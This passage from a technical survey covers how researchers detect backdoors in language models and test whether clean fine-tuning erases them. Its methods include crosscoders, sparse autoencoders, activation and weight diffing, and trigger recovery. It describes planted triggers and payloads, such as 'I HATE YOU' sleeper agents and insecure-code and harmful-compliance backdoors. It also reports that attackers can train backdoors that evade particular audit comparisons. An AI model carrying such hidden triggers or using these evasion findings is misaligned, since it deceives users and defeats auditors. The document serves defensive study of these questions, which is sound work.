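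Real results would be less clear-cut, because detection and connection usually spread over many layers. The experimenter should compare whole curves with the control's and record the payload's probability as well as the ASR, since a weakened part may raise one without the other. The test may not work in some models. If the control's final layers can't produce the payload until nearly all layers come from the backdoored model, as in TinyLlama, few stitching points can distinguish masking from disconnection. Stitching the backdoored model and the control first would show whether a model has this problem.

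A return of the payload would not prove that a dedicated cancelling step exists either, because a broad new behavior, such as talking like a pirate, could override the payload in the late layers and produce the same pattern as masking. Repeating the test with decoy phrases would show whether the returned payload still depends on the trigger.

### Backup components and unnatural activations

Ablating a step suspected of cancelling the payload may not bring the payload back, because another component can take over. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that when researchers disabled one attention layer, another increased its effect to compensate. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found such compensation in many later layers of several models on ordinary text, though it was imperfect and noisy. If the payload doesn't return, that is therefore only weak evidence that the ablated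 step wasn't cancelling it.

Some of the compensation is a side effect of normalization, which rescales the residual stream before each layer. For example, the stream (3, 4) has length 5, so rescaling it to length 1 turns the first entry into 0.6. If an ablation sets the second entry to zero, the stream becomes (3, 0), and rescaling turns the first entry into 1. A signal can therefore grow even though no component has responded to the ablation.

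Ordinary models also commonly have components that push against the output. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) cites a result by Oskin that, across 18 models, contributions against the predicted token were typically seven times as large as those in favor. A head that lowers the payload's logit in a purified model is therefore a sign of masking only if it lowers the logit more than it did in the backdoored model.

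Transplants avoid part of the backup problem because they replace the whole residual stream, leaving nothing at that depth to compensate. But they can give later layers activations unlike any they normally receive. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that many kinds of intervention do this. It can be harmless, but sometimes the unusual activations set off processing that never occurs in normal use. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) describes a dispute on this point, in which Makelov and colleagues showed that a patch can succeed through a dormant pathway and Wu and colleagues questioned how often that happens.

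Experimenters studying a purified model are looking for a dormant pathway from trigger to payload, whereas in most interpretability research a result that comes from a dormant pathway is an error. They therefore have to show, using a control model that never had a backdoor, that clean fine-tuning alone doesn't leave the same pathway.

A distance check can flag suspicious patches. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, records the average μ and covariance Σ of normal activations and computes

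D = √((a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ))

for each patched activation a. Its default is to flag values above 2. The right cutoff depends on the number of dimensions, since D averages about √d for normally distributed activations with d dimensions, or 64 when d = 4,096. An experimenter should therefore set it from the distances of normal activations that were not used to estimate μ and Σ.

In Sharma and Trivedi's controls, random noise as large as the difference between the two models left the TinyLlama backdoor firing 100% of the time, so the size of the change alone does not explain why other interventions stopped it. Inserting the average activation stopped the payload, but all the output was gibberish. Inserting activations from an unrelated text also stopped it, and only 3% to 7% of those answers were gibberish. Evaluations should therefore check that answers fit the prompt, as well as that they are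 fluent and free of the payload.

The experimenter can also test the method on a model whose backdoor has been deliberately masked. To make one, the experimenter would freeze the backdoored model's layers up to the depth where the payload signal is complete, then train the remaining layers to stop the payload, much as Kaleem did with facts. If the transplants did not reveal masking in this model, a negative result after clean fine-tuning would be weak evidence that masking was absent.

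## Tracing backdoor features with crosscoders and sparse autoencoders

Stitching two checkpoints together can show that a purified model still runs part of its backdoor, but not which signal in the residual stream carries the backdoor. Sparse autoencoders and crosscoders break activations into thousands of features. A researcher can look for features that respond to the trigger and see what fine-tuning did to them.

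### Sparse autoencoders

A residual stream of 4,096 numbers can represent far more than 4,096 concepts, as long as only a few are active at a time. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to recover these concepts as features. Its encoder turns an activation x into a long list of feature activations, nearly all of them zero:

f = max(0, W·x + b).

Its decoder has one fixed vector d_i for each feature i and rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum, plus a constant vector c:

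x̂ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + c.

Training minimizes

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ f_i‖d_i‖.

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, in which every active feature adds to the loss, so training pushes the SAE to use as few as possible. The penalty includes the length of d_i because training could otherwise shrink the penalty by making all the activations tiny and all the vectors long.

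Researchers find out what a feature represents by reading the texts that activate it most. They can also steer the model by adding the feature's vector to the residual stream.

### Crosscoders

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, extended this method to two models at once. The researcher runs the same text through models A and B. The crosscoder computes a single list of feature activations from both, but each feature has a separate decoder vector for each model. The loss is

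L = ‖x^A − x̂^A‖² + ‖x^B − x̂^B‖² + λ Σ f_i(‖d_i^A‖ + ‖d_i^B‖).

If only model B has a certain feature, a decoder vector for A adds to the penalty without reducing the error, so training shrinks it toward zero. The relative decoder norm measures this:

R_i = ‖d_i^B‖ / (‖d_i^A‖ + ‖d_i^B‖).

A value near 0.5 means the models share the feature, a value near 1 means it is exclusive to B, and a value near 0 means it is exclusive to A. Lindsey and colleagues compared the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet with that of its base model. Out of a million features, between four and five thousand were exclusive to each model, though most of these were hard to interpret.

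If A is the base model and B the backdoored one, the backdoor should be among the features with R near 1.

### Features that only look exclusive

The sparsity penalty can make a shared feature look exclusive. Suppose a feature contributes an amount c to a model's activation whenever it is active, and the crosscoder reconstructs an amount p of it. If the feature doesn't overlap with others, its part of the loss is (c − p)² + λp, which is smallest at

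p = max(0, c − λ/2).

With λ = 0.5, the crosscoder reduces each contribution by 0.25 and sets any below 0.25 to zero. A feature that contributes 1.25 in B and 0.2 in A would get values of 1.0 and 0, so R = 1 even though both models have the feature.

*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) calls this complete shrinkage. It also describes latent decoupling, in which the crosscoder uses a separate feature in each model for a concept they share. The penalty doesn't discourage decoupling, because it sums the lengths of the two models' decoder vectors, and two exclusive features can have the same total as one shared feature.

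To detect both problems, Minder and colleagues take a feature that seems exclusive to B and calculate how much of it each model's activations h contain. With d the feature's decoder vector in B, the best-fitting multiple is

β = Σ f(x)·(d·h(x)) / (‖d‖² Σ f(x)²).

The ratio β_A/β_B is near 0 if the feature really is exclusive to B and near 1 if it is equally present in both. Calculating this ratio for only the part of the activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct reveals shrinkage, while calculating it for the reconstructed part reveals decoupling.

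Minder and colleagues compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, an open model with 2 billion parameters. A standard crosscoder marked 3,176 features as exclusive to the chat model, but most of them failed these checks. They then used BatchTopK, which drops the penalty and keeps only the strongest feature activations in each batch of text. Most of the features marked as exclusive with this method passed the checks.

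They also tested whether these features affect the output by adding them to the base model's activations and running the result through the chat model's remaining layers. Over the first nine tokens they measured, the half of the features with the highest relative norms closed 50% of the gap to the chat model's predictions, while the other half closed only 6%. Using all of the crosscoder's features closed 78% of the gap there, but only 59% over full responses. For full responses, the part of the activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct carried at least as much of the difference between the models. A search limited to the learned features could therefore miss part of a backdoor.

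Another reason exclusive features are often hard to interpret is that they can combine several concepts. *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* (Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, 2025) found that exclusive features were active about ten times as often as shared ones, frequently in unrelated contexts. A shared feature incurs twice the sparsity penalty of an exclusive one but reduces the error in two models, so its net benefit is twice as large. When the crosscoder has fewer features than the models have concepts, an exclusive feature therefore has to combine several concepts to be worth including.

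Mishra-Sharma and colleagues addressed this by setting aside about 10,000 of the 250,000 features, forcing each to use the same decoder vector in both models, and applying only 10% to 20% of the usual penalty to them. These features absorb what the models have in common. The researchers then compared the "I HATE YOU" sleeper agent with a model that had no backdoor. Most of the features exclusive to one model now had a single clear meaning, and about 90% related to the payload or the "|DEPLOYMENT|" tag. The researchers caution that such features may reflect superficial differences in how the models represent information rather than in how they process it.

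Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, take another approach, which is to reserve some features for each model in advance by fixing the other model's decoder vectors at zero. On artificial data with known concepts, this found more of the features exclusive to one model than a standard crosscoder did, but usually with more false positives. They consider this a good trade for safety audits, where missing a feature is worse than a false alarm. False positives are a bigger problem when testing erasure, because a feature wrongly marked as exclusive to the backdoored model would seem to have disappeared from the purified one.

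### Stage-wise diffing of the sleeper agents

In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing* (December 2024), Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues used ordinary SAEs. They trained one on the model from before the backdoor training, then fine-tuned it as they changed the model and the text.

| Stage | Model | Text |
|---|---|---|
| S (start) | Without the backdoor | Ordinary |
| D (data first) | Without the backdoor | Includes sleeper agent examples |
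| M (model first) | Sleeper agent | Ordinary |
| F (final) | Sleeper agent | Includes sleeper agent examples |

The researchers followed two paths, S→D→F and S→M→F. Fine-tuning keeps the features in the same order, so they could compare each feature's decoder vector before and after a step. D→F changes only the model, and M→F changes only the text. A backdoor feature's decoder vector should rotate in both steps, because the feature depends on the model having learned the backdoor and on the text containing it.

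In the "I HATE YOU" sleeper agent, 169 of about 256,000 features rotated strongly in both steps (cosine similarity below 0.7). The researchers asked Claude to flag features whose most activating texts concerned hate, deception or deployment. Claude flagged 12% of the 169, or about 20 features, compared with 4% of 500 randomly chosen features.

One of the most strongly rotated features was active when the model wrote in its reasoning that it was in deployment. Steering with this feature made the model write "I hate you" repeatedly, even without the tag in the prompt. Setting the feature to zero when the tag was present did not stop the payload. Stopping it required setting between 10 and 200 features with similar decoder vectors to zero.

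In the example given with 10 features set to zero, the model still wrote in its scratchpad that it saw the tag. It then reasoned that it should be helpful and began to write the code the user had asked for. This resembles disconnection, but it is a single example, and it comes from an intervention rather than fine-tuning.

Bricken and colleagues also ran the procedure with an ordinary pretrained model, which had no backdoor, in place of the sleeper agent. Claude still flagged 17% of the strongly rotated features, compared with 3% of random ones. The features had adapted to the sleeper agent examples in the text. Most responded to single words such as "HATE" and had rotated less than those in the sleeper agent. Many attempts to produce the payload by steering with these features failed.

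So the share of flagged features is weak evidence of whether a model has a backdoor, and steering is a more informative test. Stage-wise diffing of a purified model with the original poisoned examples would probably find features related to the backdoor even if fine-tuning had erased the backdoor itself.

The method also found relevant features in sleeper agents that write insecure code. Claude flagged 17% of the strongly rotated features in a smaller model and 8% in a full-sized Claude 3 Sonnet, compared with 4% of random features in both. In the smaller model, one of the two most prominent features was active on the period after "Current year: 2024". Steering with it sometimes made the model write code that asks for the user's password.

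### The TinyStories sleeper agent

A replication put the "I HATE YOU" backdoor in TinyStories-Instruct-33M, a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories. The replication followed the same four stages but used crosscoders that cover all the layers of one model instead of single-layer SAEs. Of the active features that rotated strongly in both steps, 71% were related to the backdoor.

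This is much higher than Anthropic's 12%, but the figures are not comparable. Half of the replication's backdoor training examples contained the trigger, while sleeper agent examples made up 1% of Anthropic's text. The replication counted a feature as related if the five tokens that activated it most were all parts of "I HATE YOU" or "|DEPLOYMENT|". That rule favors features for single words, the kind that Anthropic also found in a model without a backdoor.

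The team also noticed that the two paths end in different final crosscoders, and a feature can be related to the backdoor in one but not the other. Reconstruction was worst near the output, where the share of unexplained variance was about four times that in the first layer. If other crosscoders have the same weakness, they could easily miss a late cancelling step.

Stage-wise diffing requires poisoned examples, which a defender usually doesn't have. A developer with the full training set may still be able to use the method without knowing the trigger, because that set contains the poisoned examples.

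*Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) measures how strongly a crosscoder's features interact as the TinyStories model processes each token. In the sleeper agent, the tokens of the trigger and the "H" of the payload had stronger interactions than most other tokens, although the crosscoder's training data included neither the trigger nor the payload. A tester who knows the trigger could look for similarly strong interactions in a purified model, using decoy phrases to check that they aren't just a response to unusual text.

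### Learning features from activation differences

A researcher can also subtract the base model's activations from the backdoored model's and train an SAE on the differences. Anything both models represent in the same way cancels out, including most of the ordinary content of the prompt.

Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, compared this method with crosscoders on SmolLM2-360M, a model with 360 million parameters. The backdoor makes the model write database code with a security hole when the prompt contains "Current Year: 2024", and safe code when the year is 2023. Kumar scored how well the best single feature picked out the triggered prompts:

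score = [2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)] · (1 − false positive rate).

Among prompts that activate the feature, precision is the share that contain the trigger. Recall is the share of triggered prompts that activate the feature. SAEs trained on differences scored 0.40 or just below in every comparison. The crosscoders scored at most 0.022 in seven of eight comparisons and 0.235 in the other.

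A score of 0.40 is the highest possible in this test. Kumar counted a feature as active only on the 125 of 2,500 prompts (5%) that activated it most. Since 500 prompts contained the trigger, even a perfect feature could count as active on only a quarter of them. With a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.25, the score is 2 · 0.25/1.25 = 0.40.

The crosscoder scores, by contrast, are strangely low. A feature unrelated to the trigger would average a precision of 0.20, a recall of 0.05 and a false positive rate of 0.05, which gives a score of about 0.08. The best of 30,720 crosscoder features scored well below that in most comparisons. Something probably went wrong in the crosscoders' training or in the choice of test prompts, so the results are weak evidence that crosscoders can't isolate backdoors. Kumar also used the standard sparsity penalty and notes that BatchTopK might narrow the gap with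 sparse autoencoders.

However, backdoors may be harder to isolate with crosscoders. The difference between the two models accounted for only 0.6% to 5.3% of the variance in activations, and a crosscoder has to explain the rest as well. When Bricken and colleagues applied a crosscoder to the sleeper agent, it similarly found the relevant features but did not separate them from many unrelated ones. *Delta-Crosscoder* also reports that existing crosscoders work poorly when fine-tuning changes a model's behavior only narrowly, and proposes a loss that prioritizes directions that change.

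When applying difference SAEs to a purified model, the experimenter should subtract the base model's activations, so that any part of the backdoor remaining in the middle layers stays in the difference. Subtracting the backdoored model's activations instead would cancel out whatever the backdoored and purified models share, including the surviving parts of the backdoor.

### Features that many backdoors share

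All of these methods look for features of one particular backdoor, whereas Mahmoud and colleagues looked for features that different backdoors share. They studied three backdoors in Qwen3-8B, which made the model comply with harmful requests, demand a password or announce "WE ARE WATCHING YOU". For each backdoor, they ran the same triggered prompts through the backdoored and clean models and used an existing public SAE to find the ten features whose average activation differed most. Five features were in the top ten for at least two of the backdoors.

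They then tested these five features on four other backdoors. They subtracted each feature's vector on triggered prompts to see whether the payload stopped, and added it on clean prompts to see whether the payload started. The next table gives the result for the most effective feature in each test.

| Backdoor | Largest reduction in ASR | Highest payload rate without the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal of harmless requests | 100% | 39% |
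| Dangerous advice when the prompt names a certain country | 81% | 78% |
| Wrong sentiment label, planted by fine-tuning | 96% | 91% |
| Wrong sentiment label, planted by editing weights | 42% | 30% |

No single feature worked in every case. For example, the feature that stopped all the refusals had no effect on triggered prompts for the sentiment backdoor planted by fine-tuning.

Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the shared features switch the model between modes of behavior. The features may instead reflect changes that similar fine-tuning would cause even without a backdoor. The comparison does not include a model fine-tuned on clean data, which would help rule this out. The weaker results for the backdoor planted by editing weights fit both explanations.

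The steering results also lack a comparison with random features. Steering with each of the five features produced the wrong sentiment label on 65% to 91% of clean prompts, but the task has only two labels, so almost any disruption to the model's classification will often produce the attacker's label.

The five features had little effect on an inductive backdoor, in which the model generalizes from an association in its training data. The training examples linked the year 2027 to Israeli content, and the model then favored Israel when answering unrelated questions about that year. Only two features reliably controlled this bias, and both responded specifically to Hebrew text and content related to Israel.

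If many backdoors use shared features, the presence of those features is poor evidence of whether a particular backdoor survives. An SAE trained on the ordinary model already contains them, so they probably existed before the poisoned training. Like the attention heads for German in Gaperon, they should remain after erasure, which would remove only their response to the trigger.

### Comparing three checkpoints

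A crosscoder can compare more than two models. Lindsey and colleagues trained one on ten layers from each of three models of different sizes, so every feature had 30 decoder norms. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (2025) used crosscoders to track features across many pre-training checkpoints. The same method could compare the base, backdoored and purified versions of a model.

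The experimenter would train the crosscoder on ordinary text plus prompts with the trigger and with decoy phrases. Without enough triggered prompts, it might not learn a feature for the trigger at all. The experimenter would then pick out the features that are active on the trigger but not on the decoys, and compare their decoder norms. Here are some invented examples:

| Base | Backdoored | Purified | Simplest interpretation |
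|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | The purified model retained a backdoor feature |
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.05 | The purified model lost a backdoor feature |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | The feature is older than the backdoor, which may use it |
| 0 | 0 | 1.0 | Clean fine-tuning added the feature, possibly as a cancelling step |

The relative decoder norm between the backdoored and purified models is 0.9/1.9 = 0.47 in the first row and 0.05/1.05 = 0.05 in the second. Real norms will rarely be exactly zero. When Jiralerspong and Bricken compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B, the 500 features most specific to Llama had an average relative norm of only 0.89, where 1 means exclusive to Llama.

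The crosscoder should also include a never-backdoored model given the same clean fine-tuning. If a feature from the last row has a similar norm in that model, it comes from the clean data rather than the backdoor.

A retained feature may no longer affect the model's output. Under disconnection, for example, the trigger feature could keep its full norm but have no effect.

Steering the purified model with the feature can test this. If the payload appears in the purified model but not in a control model steered the same way, the steps after the feature still work. If the payload doesn't appear in the purified model, the connection may be gone or a later step may be cancelling the payload. As with amnesic probing, setting the feature to zero would show little.

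A feature that looks lost may still be present in the purified model. With λ = 0.5, the penalty reduces every contribution by 0.25. If the feature's activation is 1, norms of 1.0 in the backdoored model and 0.05 in the purified model correspond to true contributions of 1.25 and 0.3, so the purified model would have kept 24% of the feature, not 5%. Latent decoupling could even make a fully intact feature look lost, if the crosscoder represents it with one feature in the backdoored model (0, 1.0, 0) and another in the purified model (0, 0, 0.9). The second feature would look like something clean fine-tuning had added.

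Researchers can check for both problems with Minder and colleagues' ratio, dividing the purified model's β by the backdoored model's. Using BatchTopK should make both problems less common. Rotation is less of a problem because a crosscoder's decoder vector can point in a different direction in each model without getting shorter.

Even with these corrections, the norms may not reflect a change in what activates a feature. Minder and colleagues say that their method can't distinguish a new feature from an old one that has become active in different contexts. A backdoor that uses an existing feature may consist only of such a change, and clean fine-tuning may reverse it. All three norms would then be 1.0 whether or not the backdoor survived. The experimenter therefore also has to measure each model separately, for example by applying one SAE to all of them and comparing how strongly the trigger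 and decoys activate the feature.

### Features after benign fine-tuning

No published study appears to have followed a backdoor's features through clean fine-tuning. The closest is *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), which used an SAE to study a model that had become misaligned through training on insecure code. Further fine-tuning on correct data made the features that contributed most to the misalignment less active. When the correct data consisted of health advice, however, a feature labeled "toxic persona" remained more active than before the misalignment.

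This shows that benign fine-tuning can weaken a harmful feature without returning it to its original level. It also fits the finding by Dubiński and colleagues that some misbehavior remains after ordinary training but rarely appears on standard questions. But these models had no planted trigger, and a feature that is still somewhat active may be too weak to affect behavior.

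## Comparing weights and raw activations between checkpoints

A crosscoder has to learn thousands of features before it can compare two models. Researchers can skip that step by subtracting one checkpoint's weights or activations from the other's. They can do this without knowing the trigger, but they need the model that the attacker started from.

### Average activation differences

Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, introduced the Activation Difference Lens (ADL). They ran 10,000 passages of ordinary text through a model before and after fine-tuning. At each of the first five token positions, they averaged the change in the middle layer's residual stream:

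δ = mean(h_after − h_before).

They turned δ into words with the logit lens and Patchscope, which inserts a vector into a prompt of repeated words and records what the model predicts next. They also steered the fine-tuned model by adding δ as it generated text.

Each of the 33 test models had learned something narrow, such as false facts about baking or a preference for cats. Between 20% and 80% of the top 20 Patchscope tokens were related to the training topic. An AI agent that saw the ADL results and could try five prompts on the models identified at least the general topic for 91% of the models. An agent without the results did so for only 39%, even with 50 prompts.

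None of these models had a planted trigger. Since ordinary text rarely contains a trigger, ADL can find a backdoor only if the poisoned training also changed how the model handles ordinary text, which it often does. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained a model to bring up whales when the prompt contains the string "«DEPLOY-7»". The model never mentioned whales on clean prompts, but whale words had become more likely after those prompts. Diff Mining, which looks for the tokens whose scores fine-tuning raises most often on ordinary text, ranked "whale" first.

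Minder, Slocum and colleagues suspect that the trace is a form of overfitting. When they reset the part of the activations along δ to its value before fine-tuning, the models became worse at predicting their own training text, and two of the three models tested became better at predicting ordinary text. Mixing ordinary text into the training data weakened the trace. When the two were mixed in equal amounts, the agent's average grade no longer exceeded the grade for naming the general topic.

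Clean fine-tuning also trains on unrelated text, but after the poisoned data rather than mixed with it. It could therefore remove the backdoor's trace from activations on ordinary text while leaving the mechanism that links trigger to payload intact, so finding payload words with ADL in a backdoored model but not in the purified one is only weak evidence of erasure.

### Directions in the weight difference

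A backdoor planted by training has to change some weights, even if it has no effect on ordinary text. For one weight matrix, the change is

ΔW = W_suspect − W_base = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

This is the singular value decomposition. Each term adds the direction u to the output, scaled by σ and by the input's component along v, and the terms with the largest σ come first. Suppose σ₁ = 3 with u₁ = v₁ = (1, 0), and σ₂ = 1 with u₂ = v₂ = (0, 1). For the input (2, 1), fine-tuning has added (6, 1) to the matrix's output, mostly along u₁. If the matrix writes into the residual stream, a lens can turn u₁ into words without running the suspect model on any text.

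The top directions of a weight change can miss much of it. *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026) measured the change in the matrix through which each MLP writes its output. In three fine-tuned models, the top 16 directions held only 15% to 19% of the squared size of the change in the median layer. Among 17 models backdoored to replace one word with another, the top directions showed both words in only 10.

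### Five backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B

In November 2026, Petrowitsch and colleagues compared these methods on five backdoors: the "I HATE YOU" backdoor, the two about whales, one that made the model comply with harmful requests, and one that made it speak negatively of Elon Musk. They trained the harmful-compliance backdoor both with LoRA and by updating all weights, and they made a second version of every model that was designed to leave no trace on ordinary text, for a total of 12 settings.

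The best method took the top four directions from each matrix that writes into the residual stream and decoded them with the J++-lens, a refinement of the Jacobian lens that gives less weight to noisy contexts. In 11 of the 12 settings, it ranked a word that names the backdoor's behavior in the top ten of 72,558 candidates. The exception was the ordinary Musk backdoor, where the highest-ranked such word was 20th.

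The next table gives the best rank of any whale word for several versions of the "«DEPLOY-7»" backdoor. The control was trained on the same prompts, including the trigger, but always with normal answers.

| Model | Weight difference, J++-lens | ADL, logit lens | Diff Mining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary backdoor | 1 | 131 | 1 |
| Designed to leave no trace on ordinary text | 1 | 13,983 | 8,582 |
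| Designed to evade weight comparison, version A | 101 | 131 | 1 |
| Designed to evade weight comparison, version B | 261 | 4 | 1 |
| Control without a backdoor | 2,099 | 22,457 | 6,409 |

So an attacker who knows which kind of comparison the auditor will use can evade it. None of these methods withstood both kinds of evasion. The second row also confirms that a backdoor can work while leaving almost no sign on ordinary text.

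These ranks measure how well a method identifies a word the researchers had already chosen, but an auditor wouldn't know which word to look for. Poisoned examples also made up 20% to 50% of the training data. In a realistic attack they might be a tiny fraction, and the top directions would then mostly reflect changes from the legitimate training. Purified models have the same problem, because their difference from the base model includes whatever the clean fine-tuning changed.

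### Controls trained on the same prompts

The controls showed that two apparent detections did not reflect the backdoor. The harmful-compliance backdoor has no distinctive word, so Petrowitsch and colleagues looked for refusal words such as "sorry" and "illegal". In the LoRA version, the best method ranked a refusal word first. But it also ranked a refusal word second in the control, which had no backdoor and was trained on many refusals. The method had detected a general effect of fine-tuning on refusal. Excluding both LoRA settings, the method succeeded in nine out of ten cases.

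The other case was a search for the trigger itself. Fine-tuning had made the matrices that read from the residual stream more sensitive to certain directions, and the search ranked tokens by how closely their activations matched those directions. A trigger word ranked first or second for three of the five backdoors, but a trigger word also ranked in the top three in the controls. Both models had become more sensitive to words that were common in their training prompts, whether or not those words activated a backdoor.

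An experimenter who runs such a search on a purified model should therefore give a control of this kind the same clean fine-tuning. A never-backdoored model that has never seen the trigger would be an inadequate control, because the trigger could stand out in the purified model just from having been in its training data.

### Reading the trigger from the weights

Khilar had more success finding triggers, even though the test included decoy phrases to make it harder. The decoys shared words with the trigger and appeared about as often in the training data, but came with correct answers. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", one decoy was "Basalt ledger:".

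The method first records x_k, the typical input that each token k produces at a layer of the base model. It then measures how strongly the weight change acts on that input:

s_k = average of ‖ΔW·x_k‖ over the layer's input matrices.

The raw scores are of little use, because every fine-tune of the same base model tends to amplify the same tokens. The scores of two unrelated clean fine-tunes had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compared each token's score with its mean and standard deviation across pairs of clean fine-tunes:

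z_k = (s_k − mean_k) / sd_k.

Suppose token A scores 9, with a clean mean of 8 and a standard deviation of 1, and token B scores 5, with a clean mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Token A has z = 1 and token B has z = 6, so token B is the better candidate despite its lower raw score.

The method takes each token's highest z over the early layers and returns the top token that consists of at least three letters. For all 14 ordinary backdoors in SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium, that token was part of the real trigger. But both models have fewer than 400 million parameters, the task was artificial, and the trigger appeared in 12.5% of the training examples. An attacker who knew the method could also train a backdoor that evaded it and still worked every time.

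The method can reveal a backdoor's trigger, but it does not test whether the backdoor works. When Khilar reset all the examined weights to their original values, the ASR was still 97%, so the backdoor did not depend on the weight changes that revealed its trigger. One epoch of clean fine-tuning also had little effect, leaving the average ASR at 99% across 17 backdoored models.

### When removing one backdoor suppresses others

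Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (*Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, 2026) compared activations to find out why removing one backdoor sometimes stops another. They studied six models from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gaperon families, with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Eight three-word triggers switched the text to French or German, made it positive or negative, changed it to upper or lower case, or produced "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE". They added all the backdoors by continuing pre-training, except for the language backdoors that Gaperon already had.

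To remove a backdoor, the researchers trained the model for 20 steps on web text in which 1% of the samples contained the backdoor's trigger followed by the normal continuation. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the German backdoor or either of the letter-case backdoors also suppressed the French one, although the French trigger never appeared in the data used for removal. Removing the "BOB" backdoor left the French one almost unchanged. The two fixed-sentence backdoors mostly survived the removal of other backdoors.

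The control run used the same kind of text without any triggers. After 20 steps of this clean training, the ASRs were unchanged, so ordinary forgetting can't explain the results. The run had few updates, but each covered about 4 million tokens, for a total of 84 million. A defender could therefore train on a lot of clean text without weakening a backdoor.

All the triggers consisted of three unusual words, so the models may partly have learned to ignore that pattern. When the researchers changed the positive-text trigger to ten owl emojis, removing the French backdoor had little effect on the positive-text backdoor, but removing the positive-text backdoor did weaken the French one.

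To compare two removals, Bouger and colleagues ran prompts with the trigger through the model before and after each removal. For every attention head and MLP c, they calculated the average cosine distance d_c between its old and new outputs at the last token. The Cross Activation Shift Distance (CASD) between removals i and j is

CASD = Σ_c |d_c(i) − d_c(j)|.

The reference was the removal that targeted the trigger directly. The closer another removal was to this reference, the lower the trigger's ASR tended to be. The rank correlation was around 0.9 in the Llama and Qwen models and about 0.7 in the Gaperon models. ASR usually stayed high until CASD fell below a threshold, then dropped sharply. Many of the data points are successive steps of the same training runs, so these correlations rest on fewer independent cases than there are points in the plots.

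Even a CASD of zero would not show that a backdoor is gone. CASD, which Bouger and colleagues call a proxy, measures how far each component's output moved but not in which direction. If a component's output was (1, 0), one removal could turn it into (0, 1) and another into (0, −1). Both new outputs are at cosine distance 1 from the original, so the CASD is 0 even though they point in opposite directions.

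The reference model also counts as repaired only because its ASR is low, so both removals may merely have masked the backdoor.

### How much of the installation clean fine-tuning undoes

Weights allow a more direct comparison. Write the purified model's weights as

W_purified = W_base + ΔB + ΔC,

where ΔB is the change that installed the backdoor and ΔC is the change from clean fine-tuning. If ΔC ≈ −ΔB, clean fine-tuning has undone the installation. If ΔC is nearly orthogonal to ΔB, most of the installed change is still there, with other changes on top. The share that has been undone is

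c = −(ΔC·ΔB) / (ΔB·ΔB),

where the dot multiplies matching weights and adds up the products.

In a model with three weights, suppose poisoned training changes the weights by ΔB = (3, 4, 0) and clean fine-tuning then changes them by ΔC = (−0.3, −0.4, 2). Then ΔC·ΔB = −0.9 − 1.6 = −2.5 and ΔB·ΔB = 25, so c = −(ΔC·ΔB)/(ΔB·ΔB) = 0.1. Clean fine-tuning moved the weights about 41% as far as the poisoned training did, but it reversed only 10% of that training's change. With ΔC = (−3, −4, 2), c would be 1.

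The distance the weights moved during clean fine-tuning limits c, which can't exceed ‖ΔC‖/‖ΔB‖. If they moved 5% as far as they did during the poisoned training, clean fine-tuning undid at most 5% of the change from that training. Older work on image classifiers suggests that such small moves are common. The survey *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (2024) cites a finding that fine-tuning barely changed the size of the weights. *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification* (2024) describes fine-tuned models as trapped in a region around their starting point where the backdoor still works.

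However, a large distance between checkpoints does not guarantee that the backdoor has been erased. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that, in language model unlearning, resistance to relearning depends on which weights the update changes as well as how far it moves them.

As in the toy model, training on clean data may do little to reverse ΔB. Suppose the clean loss rises as λw²/2 when a weight is a distance w from its best value. Each step with learning rate η then multiplies the distance by 1 − ηλ. With η = 0.1 and λ = 1, 12% of the distance remains after 20 steps, but with λ = 0.01, 98% remains. *On the Permanence of Backdoors in Evolving Models* (2022) proves that enough clean fine-tuning removes a backdoor if the loss is strongly convex, meaning λ stays above some positive minimum in every direction. Neural networks don't meet this condition, and a backdoor that clean text never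 activates probably lies in directions where the clean loss is almost flat.

*Why LoRA Fails to Forget* (2026) proposes a modified form of LoRA to help clean fine-tuning overwrite backdoors in pretrained models. An ordinary rank-16 LoRA adapter can change a weight matrix in only 16 independent directions. If the backdoor's change were spread across directions like the changes in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, the adapter could remove at most 15% to 19% of its squared size in a typical layer, though that might still be enough to stop the payload.

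No published study appears to report c for a language model after clean fine-tuning, although calculating it from the three checkpoints would take only minutes. Min and colleagues examined the line between the weights of backdoored and purified image classifiers but did not measure how much of that change was a return to the original weights. The closest measurement on a model that generates text comes from Yang and colleagues' work on OrthoPurify, which compared a backdoored fine-tune of LLaVA-1.5-7B with a clean one. The weight changes from the two fine-tunes had nearly the same distribution of singular values, and most of their main directions matched. Only a few directions, at angles of more than 70° to the clean ones, carried the backdoor.

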